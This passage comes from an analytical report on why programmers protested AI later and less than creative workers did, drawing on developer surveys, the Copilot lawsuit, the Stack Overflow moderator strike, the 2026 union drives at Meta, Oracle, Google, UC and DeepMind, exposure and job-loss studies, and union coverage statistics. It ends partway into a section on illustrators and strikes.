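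The 2026 figure has a similar problem. Only 14,428 people, fewer than half of those who took the survey, answered the question about favorability. Of the 14,304 who answered a question on trust, just 74 chose the option for people who were unsure or did not use AI. The 62 percent therefore describes programmers who use AI and is a poor guide to those who avoid it.

Stack Overflow also reported that 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The company had reworded the question, so the two figures don't show a trend. Earlier surveys asked people to place themselves on a scale from distrust to trust. In 2026 the most popular answer, with 48 percent, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output." A programmer who distrusts AI and checks every line could choose that answer.

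Respondents choose whether to take the survey each year, which could bias the results in either direction. AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer questions about AI, but programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Overflow are less likely to see the survey. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between these programmers and the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 99 percent of whom disliked generative AI.

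Programmers use the tools heavily as well as widely. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 73 percent of those with coding assistants or agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) use them daily. Among daily users of AI, 71 percent view it favorably, which is above the average, though people who like a tool use it more.

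Programmers who like AI tools do not necessarily like their jobs. In the 2026 survey, 33 percent of respondents were unhappy at work and only 22 percent were happy. A programmer can enjoy working with AI and still object to what an employer does with it, and the protests of 2026 came largely from that combination.

### Credit, quality and volunteers' time

Programmers did protest between 2022 and 2025, but mostly over work they had done for free.

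Their first target was GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website that hosts many open-source projects. In June 2022 GitHub began selling Copilot, an assistant trained on public code from the site that suggests code as a programmer types. Within days the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, urged programmers to leave GitHub. In November anonymous programmers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, which made the model Copilot used. The same lawyers later filed *Andersen* for the illustrators.

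Open-source licenses usually require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the license text attached. The plaintiffs alleged that Copilot could reproduce licensed code with both removed. They had already let anyone copy their work, and they wanted the credit they had asked for in return. They put the minimum damages at $9 billion, assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one such suggestion and that each suggestion broke the law in three ways, at $2,500 per violation.

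In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claims over missing credit because the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He let stand a claim that the companies had broken open-source licenses, and he allowed the plaintiffs to appeal the question of identical copies before the rest of the case went further.

The next dispute was at Stack Overflow itself. In December 2022 its volunteer moderators banned answers written by ChatGPT, which looked plausible, were often wrong, and took seconds to produce. The following May the company told moderators to stop removing answers just because they looked machine-written. It argued that nobody could detect AI text reliably and that moderators were driving away innocent users. Moderators went on strike on June 5, 2023, leaving the company to handle spam and bad answers, and returned in August after the company negotiated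 new rules with them.

The strikers also objected that the company had stopped publishing its regular archive of the site's questions and answers. Unlike the ArtStation illustrators, who wanted to keep their work away from AI developers, these programmers wanted theirs to stay free for everyone to download, even though AI developers were downloading it too.

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers or replaced them with messages of protest. Moderators restored the text, and one contributor reported a seven-day suspension. The users had a weak legal case, since everyone who posts on the site grants a permanent license to reuse the post with credit. They objected partly because chatbots seldom give credit and partly because a company was selling what volunteers had donated.

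Some open-source projects have gone further and banned AI-written contributions. The council that runs Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted for a ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In May, NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a policy that presumes AI-generated code is legally tainted. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a ban in 2025 because its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and it was unclear who could certify a model's output.

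Workload became a larger complaint as the tools spread. A volunteer may need an hour to find out that a contribution a stranger generated in a minute doesn't work. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for security reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Other projects required disclosure instead of banning AI-assisted work. Fedora, another version of Linux, adopted this policy in 2025 and also required contributors to take responsibility for the work.

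Jobs were at most a background concern in these disputes. The Copilot suit and the deleted answers were mainly about credit, the moderators' strike was about quality and who had the authority to enforce it, and the open-source bans were about both legal risk and volunteers' time. The people Kyi and colleagues interviewed were likewise more protective of personal projects than of work done for an employer.

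The people in these disputes also had unusual freedom to act. Volunteer moderators lose no wages when they stop work, and the maintainers of an open-source project can reject any contribution. Many of the same people had less freedom at their paid jobs, where a manager chose the tools.

### Why offices stayed quiet

High pay gave programmers less reason to complain, and so did the ease of changing jobs, as Hirschman would predict. Stack Overflow describes the years before 2020 as a time when a programmer could "trip over a job offer." Technology companies have also offered generous perks for decades to head off organizing, according to *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US* (Merchant, 2026). Union contracts cover only 4.4 percent of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations, so few programmers had a union to make demands for them.

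Stock ownership gave many programmers a share in the technology's success. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, traces the practice to Hewlett-Packard's stock incentives of the late 1930s and lists it, along with high pay, among the reasons unions stayed rare in technology. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and holds $300,000 of the company's shares would gain $30,000, or 15 percent of a year's salary, if investors liked the company's AI plans and the price rose 10 percent. A screenwriter gets nothing comparable when a studio saves money with AI. However, employees who leave usually forfeit shares that have not yet vested.

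Programmers also used the tools themselves. A game studio with a voice clone can generate a line without calling the actor, but in 2023 a manager who couldn't program could do very little with Copilot's suggestions. Any gain in speed went first to the programmer, who might finish early or take on more ambitious work. This advantage has probably shrunk as agents have spread. In 2025, 31 percent of Stack Overflow's survey respondents used agents, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59 percent did.

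Only 15 percent of survey respondents who were learning to program saw AI as a threat to their jobs in 2024, and the share was the same in 2025. Jobs for young developers were already falling in those years, so the low share may reflect students' optimism more than their prospects.

### Recording the mouse at Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, under which it was installing software on the work computers of its US employees, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots in a set list of work applications. Meta already owned its employees' code, but it wanted these recordings because its AI agents were good at coding and still bad at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

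On May 12 Meta employees put up flyers in at least five American offices. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that the flyers, left in meeting rooms, in restrooms and by vending machines, called the mouse-tracking program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory." The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over working conditions, even without a union.

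The flyers pointed to the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, whose signers demanded that Meta not collect computer-use data from employees, contractors or interns to train AI. They complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review and that executives could opt out when others could not. They also warned that the software would inevitably pick up Social Security numbers and health information. They did not ask Meta in the petition to stop using AI to write code.

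*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 people had signed the Meta petition by mid-June. The total later passed 1,800, about 2 percent of the 78,865 people Meta employed before that spring's layoffs. The signers included designers and product managers as well as engineers. Two percent is a small share for a petition, since workers risk far less by signing one than by striking, but many people signed with their full names and job titles while the company was preparing to cut a tenth of its staff.

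In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, probably in part because of the petition. It suspended the program only after a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, as Washenko (2026) reported on June 22 in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. In September Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended but not canceled. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the program came back.

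The tracking was only one of the grievances at Meta. The company cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and reassigned another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Futurism reported that AI use had also become a factor in performance reviews. Some of the people reassigned to AI teams expected to label data, and wrote in an internal chat that they would rather lose their jobs. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that Meta had used AI and keystroke monitoring to pick people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*).

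A Meta employee in London who had considered quitting instead began recruiting colleagues into United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of Britain's Communication Workers Union. The organizer told Bansal that colleagues used to regard their situation as "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal," but that monitoring and a loss of dignity had changed their minds. An organizer has reasons to sound hopeful, but the account does explain why layoffs alone had not been enough to make people organize, since they had accepted that risk in return for high pay.

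### Oracle's letter and Google's petition

Laid-off Oracle workers began organizing in April 2026, after they had lost most of their leverage. Hundreds from several countries joined a Slack channel, with help from Kaitlin Cort, who founded What We Will, a group for technology workers affected by AI. More than 600 signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer healthcare coverage. They alleged that Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them.

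Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, which turned a collective demand back into several hundred private complaints. The workers sent the letters through a ticketing system, where anonymous staff answered without explanation, and they got nothing. Oracle could do this because its former employees had no work left to withhold and no union that the company had to deal with.

Google employees have had a union since 2021, the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. It has staff support but lacks full bargaining power. On July 16, 2026, union members took a petition for job security to the company's headquarters. It had 4,500 signatures, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). The union wants Google to offer voluntary exit packages before forcing anyone out, end quotas in performance ratings, and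 protect workers on visas.

None of these demands mentions AI, but members connect them with it. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer of 14 years, told Bansal that engineers faced a "vice from both sides": managers demanded more work and also that engineers use AI, which he thought did not work well enough to do it. He missed the security of knowing that other companies would hire him, and an engineering culture that took pride in careful, deliberate work, which he thought had given way to a demand for speed. He said that conversations about organizing had doubled in a year, and that the union was putting job security first because it would need that before it could make stronger demands.

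### A union contract at the University of California

On May 21, 2026, more than 2,100 technology workers at the University of California asked the state's labor board to add them to University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE), a union within the Communications Workers of America. The enlarged unit has 8,400 workers, and UPTE believes it is the largest technology union in the United States.

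Many reports, including Brumer's (2026) campus newspaper article *IT employees across UC vote to join UPTE-CWA 9119 union*, said that University of California (UC) tech workers voted to unionize. The union also called it a vote. UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive* more precisely describes majority support and a petition to the board. The board's recognition was still pending when the union announced its victory.

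Application programmers joined UPTE alongside database administrators, systems analysts and instructional designers. In *2,100 tech workers vote to join UPTE!*, Russell and Goldstein describe hundreds of volunteers contacting colleagues online and visiting remote workers at home. Programmers are harder to organize than a film crew or a newsroom partly because many of them rarely meet.

The new members join an existing contract instead of having to win a first one. The university must offer any worker it would otherwise lay off the first vacant position that worker is qualified for. It must also negotiate with the union over the introduction of new AI tools, but the union can't forbid a tool. CWA, the parent union, names AI governance as one of the campaign's main issues, along with layoff protections and wages.

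Max Belasco, an analyst at the university's Los Angeles campus and an organizer of the campaign, cites a union survey in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (2026). Of the respondents, 65 percent had been asked to take on extra work because of staff shortages, and only 22 percent felt secure in their positions. Some feared that the university would fill the vacancies with AI. The union was running a campaign, so it was hardly a neutral pollster. The workers had not faced mass layoffs themselves, but they were watching private companies dismiss tens of thousands of people and trying to get protection in advance.

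Their demands mostly concern who makes decisions about AI, and neither Belasco nor Dan Russell, UPTE's president, objects to programmers using it. Belasco complained that outside consultants, rather than the people who run the systems, were advising the university on AI. Russell accepted that AI could make staff more productive "on paper" but warned that hasty cuts would leave systems more vulnerable.

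This was the only 2026 action that gave workers an enforceable contract, and it happened where a union of more than 6,000 members already existed. Olson's argument fits the case well because the 2,100 workers didn't have to build an organization from nothing, and what they would gain from joining was already in writing.

### DeepMind and the military contracts

The most famous union drive of 2026, at Google DeepMind, has the least to do with AI replacing programmers. DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and is based in London. In late April, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose." In early May, the Communication Workers Union reported that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for union recognition.

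Nolan (2026) explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members voted, though several reports described this as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionize. The result therefore shows that people who had already joined a union wanted it recognized, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

The workers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. These demands count only partly as mobilization because they concern how customers use the AI that DeepMind's staff build, though a right to refuse projects would directly change the staff's own work.

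Google declined to recognize the unions on May 20 but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on November 12 the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By December 1 the employees were expecting a ballot of about 1,200 London staff.

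Even if the DeepMind staff win, they might not get what they want. Steinhorn reports that the company's legal position is that staff may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts it accepts. The researchers have unusual leverage, since their skills are scarce and the company fears losing them. Some told Steinhorn that they should organize before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. For these employees, the threat of automation affects the timing of the drive more than its aims.

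Politics has drawn in other technology workers. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who helps run the Tech Workers Coalition, which teaches technology workers to organize, told KQED that he became active after Israel used Google technology in Gaza (*Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, 2026). Changes in the law have helped too. In November Google opened its British offices to recruiters from another union, Prospect, after Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

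### Layoffs, mandates and monitoring

Programmers used to accept managers' decisions in return for high pay and plenty of other jobs, but layoffs have weakened that arrangement. By Bansal's count, close to 400,000 technology workers lost their jobs between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that workers have lost bargaining power as a result, and former Google employees quoted by Nolan think so too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and several resigned over it. Google then gave up the contract, but employees who threaten to resign now have fewer other jobs to go to.

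Layoffs can't explain the timing by themselves. Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University who studies technology workers' collective action, told Bansal that rolling layoffs began in late 2022, more than three years before the Meta flyers. Mazo adds that AI companies have since given employers a justification for cutting programmers, by promising that software could do their work. Workers dismissed because of AI have less reason to wait for their jobs to return than workers dismissed because business is bad, who may be rehired later.

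Mandates and monitoring gave angry programmers something specific to oppose, as Netflix's dubbing clause and Etsy's new terms did for voice actors and online sellers. Meta's program had a name, a launch date and an executive who could cancel it, while a slow decline in hiring has none of these. Requiring everyone to use AI also takes away the control that had made the tools attractive, because employees whose reviews depend on AI use cannot ignore its suggestions the way programmers who chose Copilot in 2023 could.

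Many technology workers still feel that AI has made them stronger. For *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed technology workers through a newsletter popular with product managers, so not all of their respondents are programmers.

| Effect of AI on how respondents see themselves professionally | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified: can do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined: role is changing, neither clearly good nor bad | 27.4% |
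| Destabilized: less sure where they stand | 13.9% |
| Diminished: less essential or valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

People who felt amplified by AI were much more optimistic about their careers than those who felt diminished by it. Among all respondents, 82 percent thought AI had made them measurably more productive, but 51 percent worried that employers would expect more work for the same pay. Only 22 percent worried about losing their job to AI. The share with significant burnout rose from 44.7 percent to 55.7 percent in a year.

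That worry can lead programmers to unionize or to leave their employers. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5 percent of respondents worked in an organization of one, up from 3.9 percent a year before. The company suggests that AI agents are helping programmers work on their own. But hiring was poor, so some may have had no choice, and the share who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed barely changed.

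The five actions of 2026 involved a minority of technology workers, and none was a strike. The workers' demands were about layoffs, surveillance and control over decisions. None of the actions sought a ban on AI coding or a protection like the screenwriters' against being required to write with AI. The University of California's programmers are the best placed to ask for a similar protection, because they can already bargain over new AI tools.

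## Does harm to jobs predict protest?

The simplest explanation of who mobilizes, that the occupations AI hurts most protest most, does not fit programmers. Economists have measured harm independently of the protests by scoring how much of each occupation's work AI could do, counting the jobs and commissions that disappeared after ChatGPT, and asking workers how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to AI. Programmers rank at or near the top on all three measures, but they were the last of the five occupations to organize in numbers.

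### How an exposure score works

The most widely used exposure score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It is based on the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. As Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks. For example, an occupation with 20 equally important tasks, 10 with full weight and four with half weight, would score (10 + 2) ÷ 20, or 0.60.

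Makridis scores composers at about 0.70, special effects artists and animators at 0.54, actors at 0.18 and dancers at 0.04. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives computer and mathematical occupations an average of 0.741, the highest of any major group. Protest followed almost the opposite order. Actors struck in 2023 and again in 2024, while programmers mostly adopted the tools.

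The scores cover only language models, so they miss image generators and voice cloning. That might explain the actors but not the programmers, because language models write code.

A high score also does not mean that jobs will disappear. When a task takes half as long, an employer can cut staff or ask for twice as much work. Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, compared the scores with the government's ten-year employment projections. Among occupations with similar scores, projected changes in employment ranged from a loss of about 40 percent to a gain of about 40 percent. Statisticians and typists are both highly exposed, but the number of statisticians is projected to grow while the number of typists falls. Song and colleagues also found that people who left exposed, declining occupations had 5.2 times higher odds of moving to another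 declining occupation than to a growing one. By Hirschman's argument, workers with such poor options for leaving have the most reason to complain where they are.

Anthropic publishes a different kind of score, based on use. It counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and gives half weight to uses in which Claude assists workers instead of doing the task for them.

### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

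Lost work shows up on freelance websites sooner than on payrolls, because a client can stop posting jobs overnight. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) analyzes about 1.4 million jobs posted on a large international platform between July 2021 and July 2023. The researchers grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared kinds of work that AI might take over with data entry, video and audio jobs, which they expected it to affect much less. The table shows the fall in posts relative to that comparison group.

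| Type of freelance work | After the release of | Relative fall in job posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | 30% |
| Software, app and web development | ChatGPT | 21% |
| Graphic design | Image generators | 18% |
| 3D modeling | Image generators | 16% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | 10% |

Job posts fell further in fields where more people searched Google for ChatGPT together with that kind of work, which makes it less likely that the decline was a coincidence.

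Programming lost a slightly larger share of job posts than graphic design. Illustrators filled ArtStation's front page with protest images in the first months of this decline, but programmers did nothing similar about their jobs. Writers also don't fit the idea that harm to jobs predicts protest. Freelance writers lost the most work, but the writers who went on strike in May 2023 were screenwriters, whose employers were not yet known to be using AI for scripts.

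The size of the loss is uncertain. Demirci and colleagues studied one platform and mostly small, fixed-price jobs, and their data cover only the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI, cites a different kind of study, which found that writing jobs on one platform fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. The gap between 2 and 30 percent partly reflects what each team counted. Many posts never lead to a hire, so posts can fall much more than hires.

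In the *Management Science* version of their study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) also found that the remaining jobs in writing and coding were more complex and better paid, but that more freelancers competed for each one. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a similar split. Posts for "about us" pages and real estate descriptions fell by more than half, while posts for machine learning and for more creative text and video increased.

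### Young workers, and the dispute over the cause

Payroll records cover ordinary employees and a much later period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month in the records of the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

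The gap comes from reduced hiring. Employers took on fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

The result hardly changes when the economists leave out computer occupations, so programmers alone don't explain it, though they fit the pattern. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that employment among young American developers had fallen by 20 percent while listings for software jobs had risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) pointed out that, counting all ages, the United States had more developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, at slightly higher average pay.

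Several economists doubt that AI is responsible for the decline. Frank and colleagues found in monthly unemployment insurance claims that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and moved with interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, warn in *Looking for the Ladder* that a narrow focus on AI could lead to the wrong remedies. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame part of the decline on remote work, which spread through many of the same occupations.

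In a reply titled *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates do not explain why the decline fell so heavily on entry-level hiring. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Allowing for remote work narrows that gap only from 18 percentage points to 15, but allowing for education weakens their result more, halving the gap to 9 points. The gap is also much smaller in a large Census Bureau survey than in ADP's records.

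Meng and Chen found the same kind of decline in public data, about 16 percent for the youngest workers in exposed industries. But the same calculation gives a decline of 15 to 18 percent for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. One difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but they seem to have kept their jobs this time.

Nobody has settled how much of this AI caused. Who bears the loss may matter more for explaining protest. A graduate who never gets a first programming job has no employer to petition and no colleagues to organize with, and may not count as a programmer. Experienced developers can easily overlook the people their company did not hire. Illustrators know when they lose a commission, and many say they have lost income. The technology layoffs of 2026 were closer to the illustrators' experience. They hit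 people who had colleagues and a specific employer, and petitions or open letters followed at Meta and Oracle.

### What workers expect

People may protest over harm they expect, as the screenwriters did. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among the rest. Only AI users answered this question in the earlier waves, so the average for all workers describes early 2026.

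Hartley and colleagues then tested whether job market data supported the fear by comparing more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Where exposure predicted 10 percentage points more AI use, job postings fell 2.7 percent further, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates rule out an extra fall in postings of more than about 8 percent. Layoffs did not differ significantly either.

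There are two reasons for caution. Using Anthropic's score instead, the team found a statistically significant 11 percent fall in postings. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because companies already cutting costs may push their staff hardest to use AI, which would make AI look like the cause of the cuts. That objection is fair, but the 11 percent figure could still be right. The postings data also stop in February 2025, before most programmers were using agents.

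These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring could easily fail to show up in figures for workers of all ages.

If fear does not follow layoffs, it follows several other things:

- Exposure: workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21 percent, against 16 percent in less exposed ones.
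- Hours of use: among people in the same broad occupation, ten more hours a week with AI went with a fear 3.2 percentage points higher.
- Type of use: the more fearful half of AI users were likelier to use it for programming (16.9 percent against 12.8), and the less fearful half for writing (48.5 percent against 33.9).

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it, so someone who watches it write working code concludes that it could do their job, while someone who uses it to draft emails sees a helpful assistant. But worry about AI could also lead workers to use it more, to keep up.

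Other surveys suggest that programmers became more worried over time. ADP Research Institute's *Linking generative AI exposure to worker sentiment* (2024) drew on a survey of nearly 35,000 workers in 18 countries. Among those who expected AI to affect their job, 48 percent in information technology and telecoms thought it would replace some or most of what they did. The share was 56 percent in arts and culture and 61 percent in retail, catering and leisure, where AI was much less useful.

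By 2025, workers in several computing occupations were more worried than most about losing their jobs to generative AI. That year SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, asked 20,262 workers how likely this was to happen to them in the next five years. Across the 46 occupations with enough answers to analyze, most people put the chance at 10 percent or less. (The average could still be 20 percent, because a worried minority would pull it up.) In five occupations the median answer was at least 20 percent, and four of those were in computing.

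The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they cannot measure the change. Still, they make it unlikely that programmers stayed quiet because they felt safe. In 2025 programmers were among the most worried workers in the country, yet very few had organized over their jobs.

### Good enough, or poor but cheap

Workers in the five occupations express both forms of the perceived quality threat, that AI output is good enough to replace theirs and that it is poor but cheap. Voice actors fear good copies, since a clone is useful only if it sounds like them. Illustrators complain more often that the pictures are bad and that clients and the public accept them anyway. Programmers are divided. Some, like Dan Freedman of Google, think AI falls short of what managers demand, while survey answers suggest that people who use it for programming find it alarmingly capable.

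Working creatives told Adobe (2026) something close to the illustrators' complaint, that "acceptable-but-unremarkable" AI work was taking over smaller projects such as social media posts. Adobe also reported that 84.8 percent of American creative professionals felt positive about AI, almost the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. Adobe has an interest in favorable results because it sells AI design tools, and Jiang and colleagues' sample may lean negative, so opinion across the whole field probably lies somewhere between.

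Programmers mostly went on adopting AI tools through 2025, even though they saw firsthand how quickly the models improved at coding. Coding is the clearest test of whether workers mobilize because AI's output has become good enough, since protest should then have grown as the models improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

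Protest in the other occupations didn't rise steadily as the models improved either. Screenwriters struck when the models were weak and settled early in 2026, when the models were far stronger. The ArtStation protest came in the first months of popular image generators, whose pictures were much cruder than today's. Musicians became more active as generated music improved, but their record labels were signing licensing deals at the same time, and the AFM's lawsuit is about those deals.

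Better models may still have had an indirect effect in 2026 by giving employers a reason for the layoffs, mandates and monitoring that programmers protested.

The belief that AI is poor but cheap works better as an explanation of protest on one prediction and worse on the other. As it predicts, the artists who rate AI's output lowest do seem to be the most active. But their low ratings may result from opposition to AI rather than cause it. Most of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never used AI in their work, so they had less chance to be impressed by it.

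If harm to jobs predicted protest, workers would also protest where buyers care least about quality. The freelance studies find that this is in simple jobs such as "about us" pages and real estate descriptions. Yet the people who did those jobs have not protested on the same scale as film and television writers and game and film artists, who staged the largest protests and whose clients are among the most demanding.

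### A tool for the worker or a product for the client

The same AI model can be a tool a worker controls or a product a client buys instead of hiring the worker. An image generator gives a publisher a finished book cover, whereas Copilot in 2023 was of little use without a programmer.

Studies of software companies suggest that this was still partly true of agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted coding assistants or agents at different times. Both tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, where colleagues took longer, asked for more revisions and left more comments. Such a company can produce code faster but still needs people who understand it.

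Many programmers value the tools. Hale (2026) reported in December that a "shockingly high number" of developers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10 percent raise in 2027. In November, Woollacott (2026) had reported that many developers were anxious about their careers as AI changed their role. These findings are compatible, because a developer who expects employers to want people skilled with AI has good reason both to worry and to seek more access to it.

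Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the distinction between tool and substitute across the whole economy, using Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with its help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. Working with Claude's help showed no such decline, and for workers in their forties it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. The same technology can therefore help experienced developers while replacing beginners, and the experienced developers are the ones with jobs from which to organize.

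Control over the tool explains a good deal about the early years, when clients could use AI in place of illustrators and voice actors, while employed programmers used it themselves. It also helps explain 2026, when employers began to decide how programmers would use AI. It does not explain why freelance web developers stayed quiet. Their clients also began to manage without them, since job posts for software and web work fell by 21 percent, slightly more than for graphic design. If the threat of replacement were enough to set off a protest, these developers should have reacted as the illustrators did. But illustrators met on ArtStation as colleagues who looked at each other's work, whereas freelancers on a bidding site meet as rivals, and each fall in the number of posts leaves more of them competing for the same job.

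## Unions, employment status and labor law

Freelance web developers lost about as much work as graphic designers after 2022, and neither group could have gone on strike over it as the screenwriters did. American law protects employees who bargain collectively, but not self-employed people. How people in an occupation sell their work therefore largely determines whether they can have a union, so the effects of labor market structure and unionization are hard to test separately.

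### Who has a union

Union contracts covered 11.2 percent of American wage and salary workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Coverage was lower in computing and the arts, but slightly above average in film and sound recording.

| Group of workers, 2025 | Covered by a union contract | Median weekly pay, union members | Median weekly pay, nonunion workers |
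|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.2% | $1,404 | $1,174 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 4.4% | $1,665 | $2,045 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 7.6% | $2,032 | $1,387 |
| Film and sound recording industries | 12.8% | not published | $1,447 |

Among full-time workers, union members earned 47 percent more than nonunion workers in the arts and 19 percent less in computing. These gaps do not measure the effect of unions on pay, because union and nonunion workers also differ in age, location and employer. Unionized computer workers, for example, are probably more likely to work for government. The gap in the arts is also unstable. It was only 10 percent in 2024, and the bureau asks just a quarter of its survey sample about unions. Still, programmers looking for evidence that unions raise pay would not have found it in these figures.

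The coverage rates leave out the self-employed, who make up much of the creative workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Craft and Fine Artists*, 58 percent of the group that includes illustrators worked for themselves in 2025. The share was 65 percent in the bureau's *Writers and Authors*, which includes screenwriters, and 47 percent in 2024 in its *Musicians and Singers*. Programmers are mostly employees. The closest figure for them comes from an unofficial, international source, Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which 10.5 percent worked in an organization of one.

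Union coverage in the arts is even lower than it appears because many artists are self-employed. Only 42 percent of craft and fine artists are employees. If union contracts covered those employees at the average rate for arts occupations, they would reach only about 3 percent of all craft and fine artists.

The official count probably understates union coverage among performers because it records only a person's main job. An actor who earns a living mostly in a restaurant counts as a restaurant worker. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, but the count includes only 51,000 people with union coverage in all of film and sound recording.

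### Why most illustrators cannot strike

Suppose 200 illustrators who draw book covers agree that none of them will work for less than $2,000 a cover.

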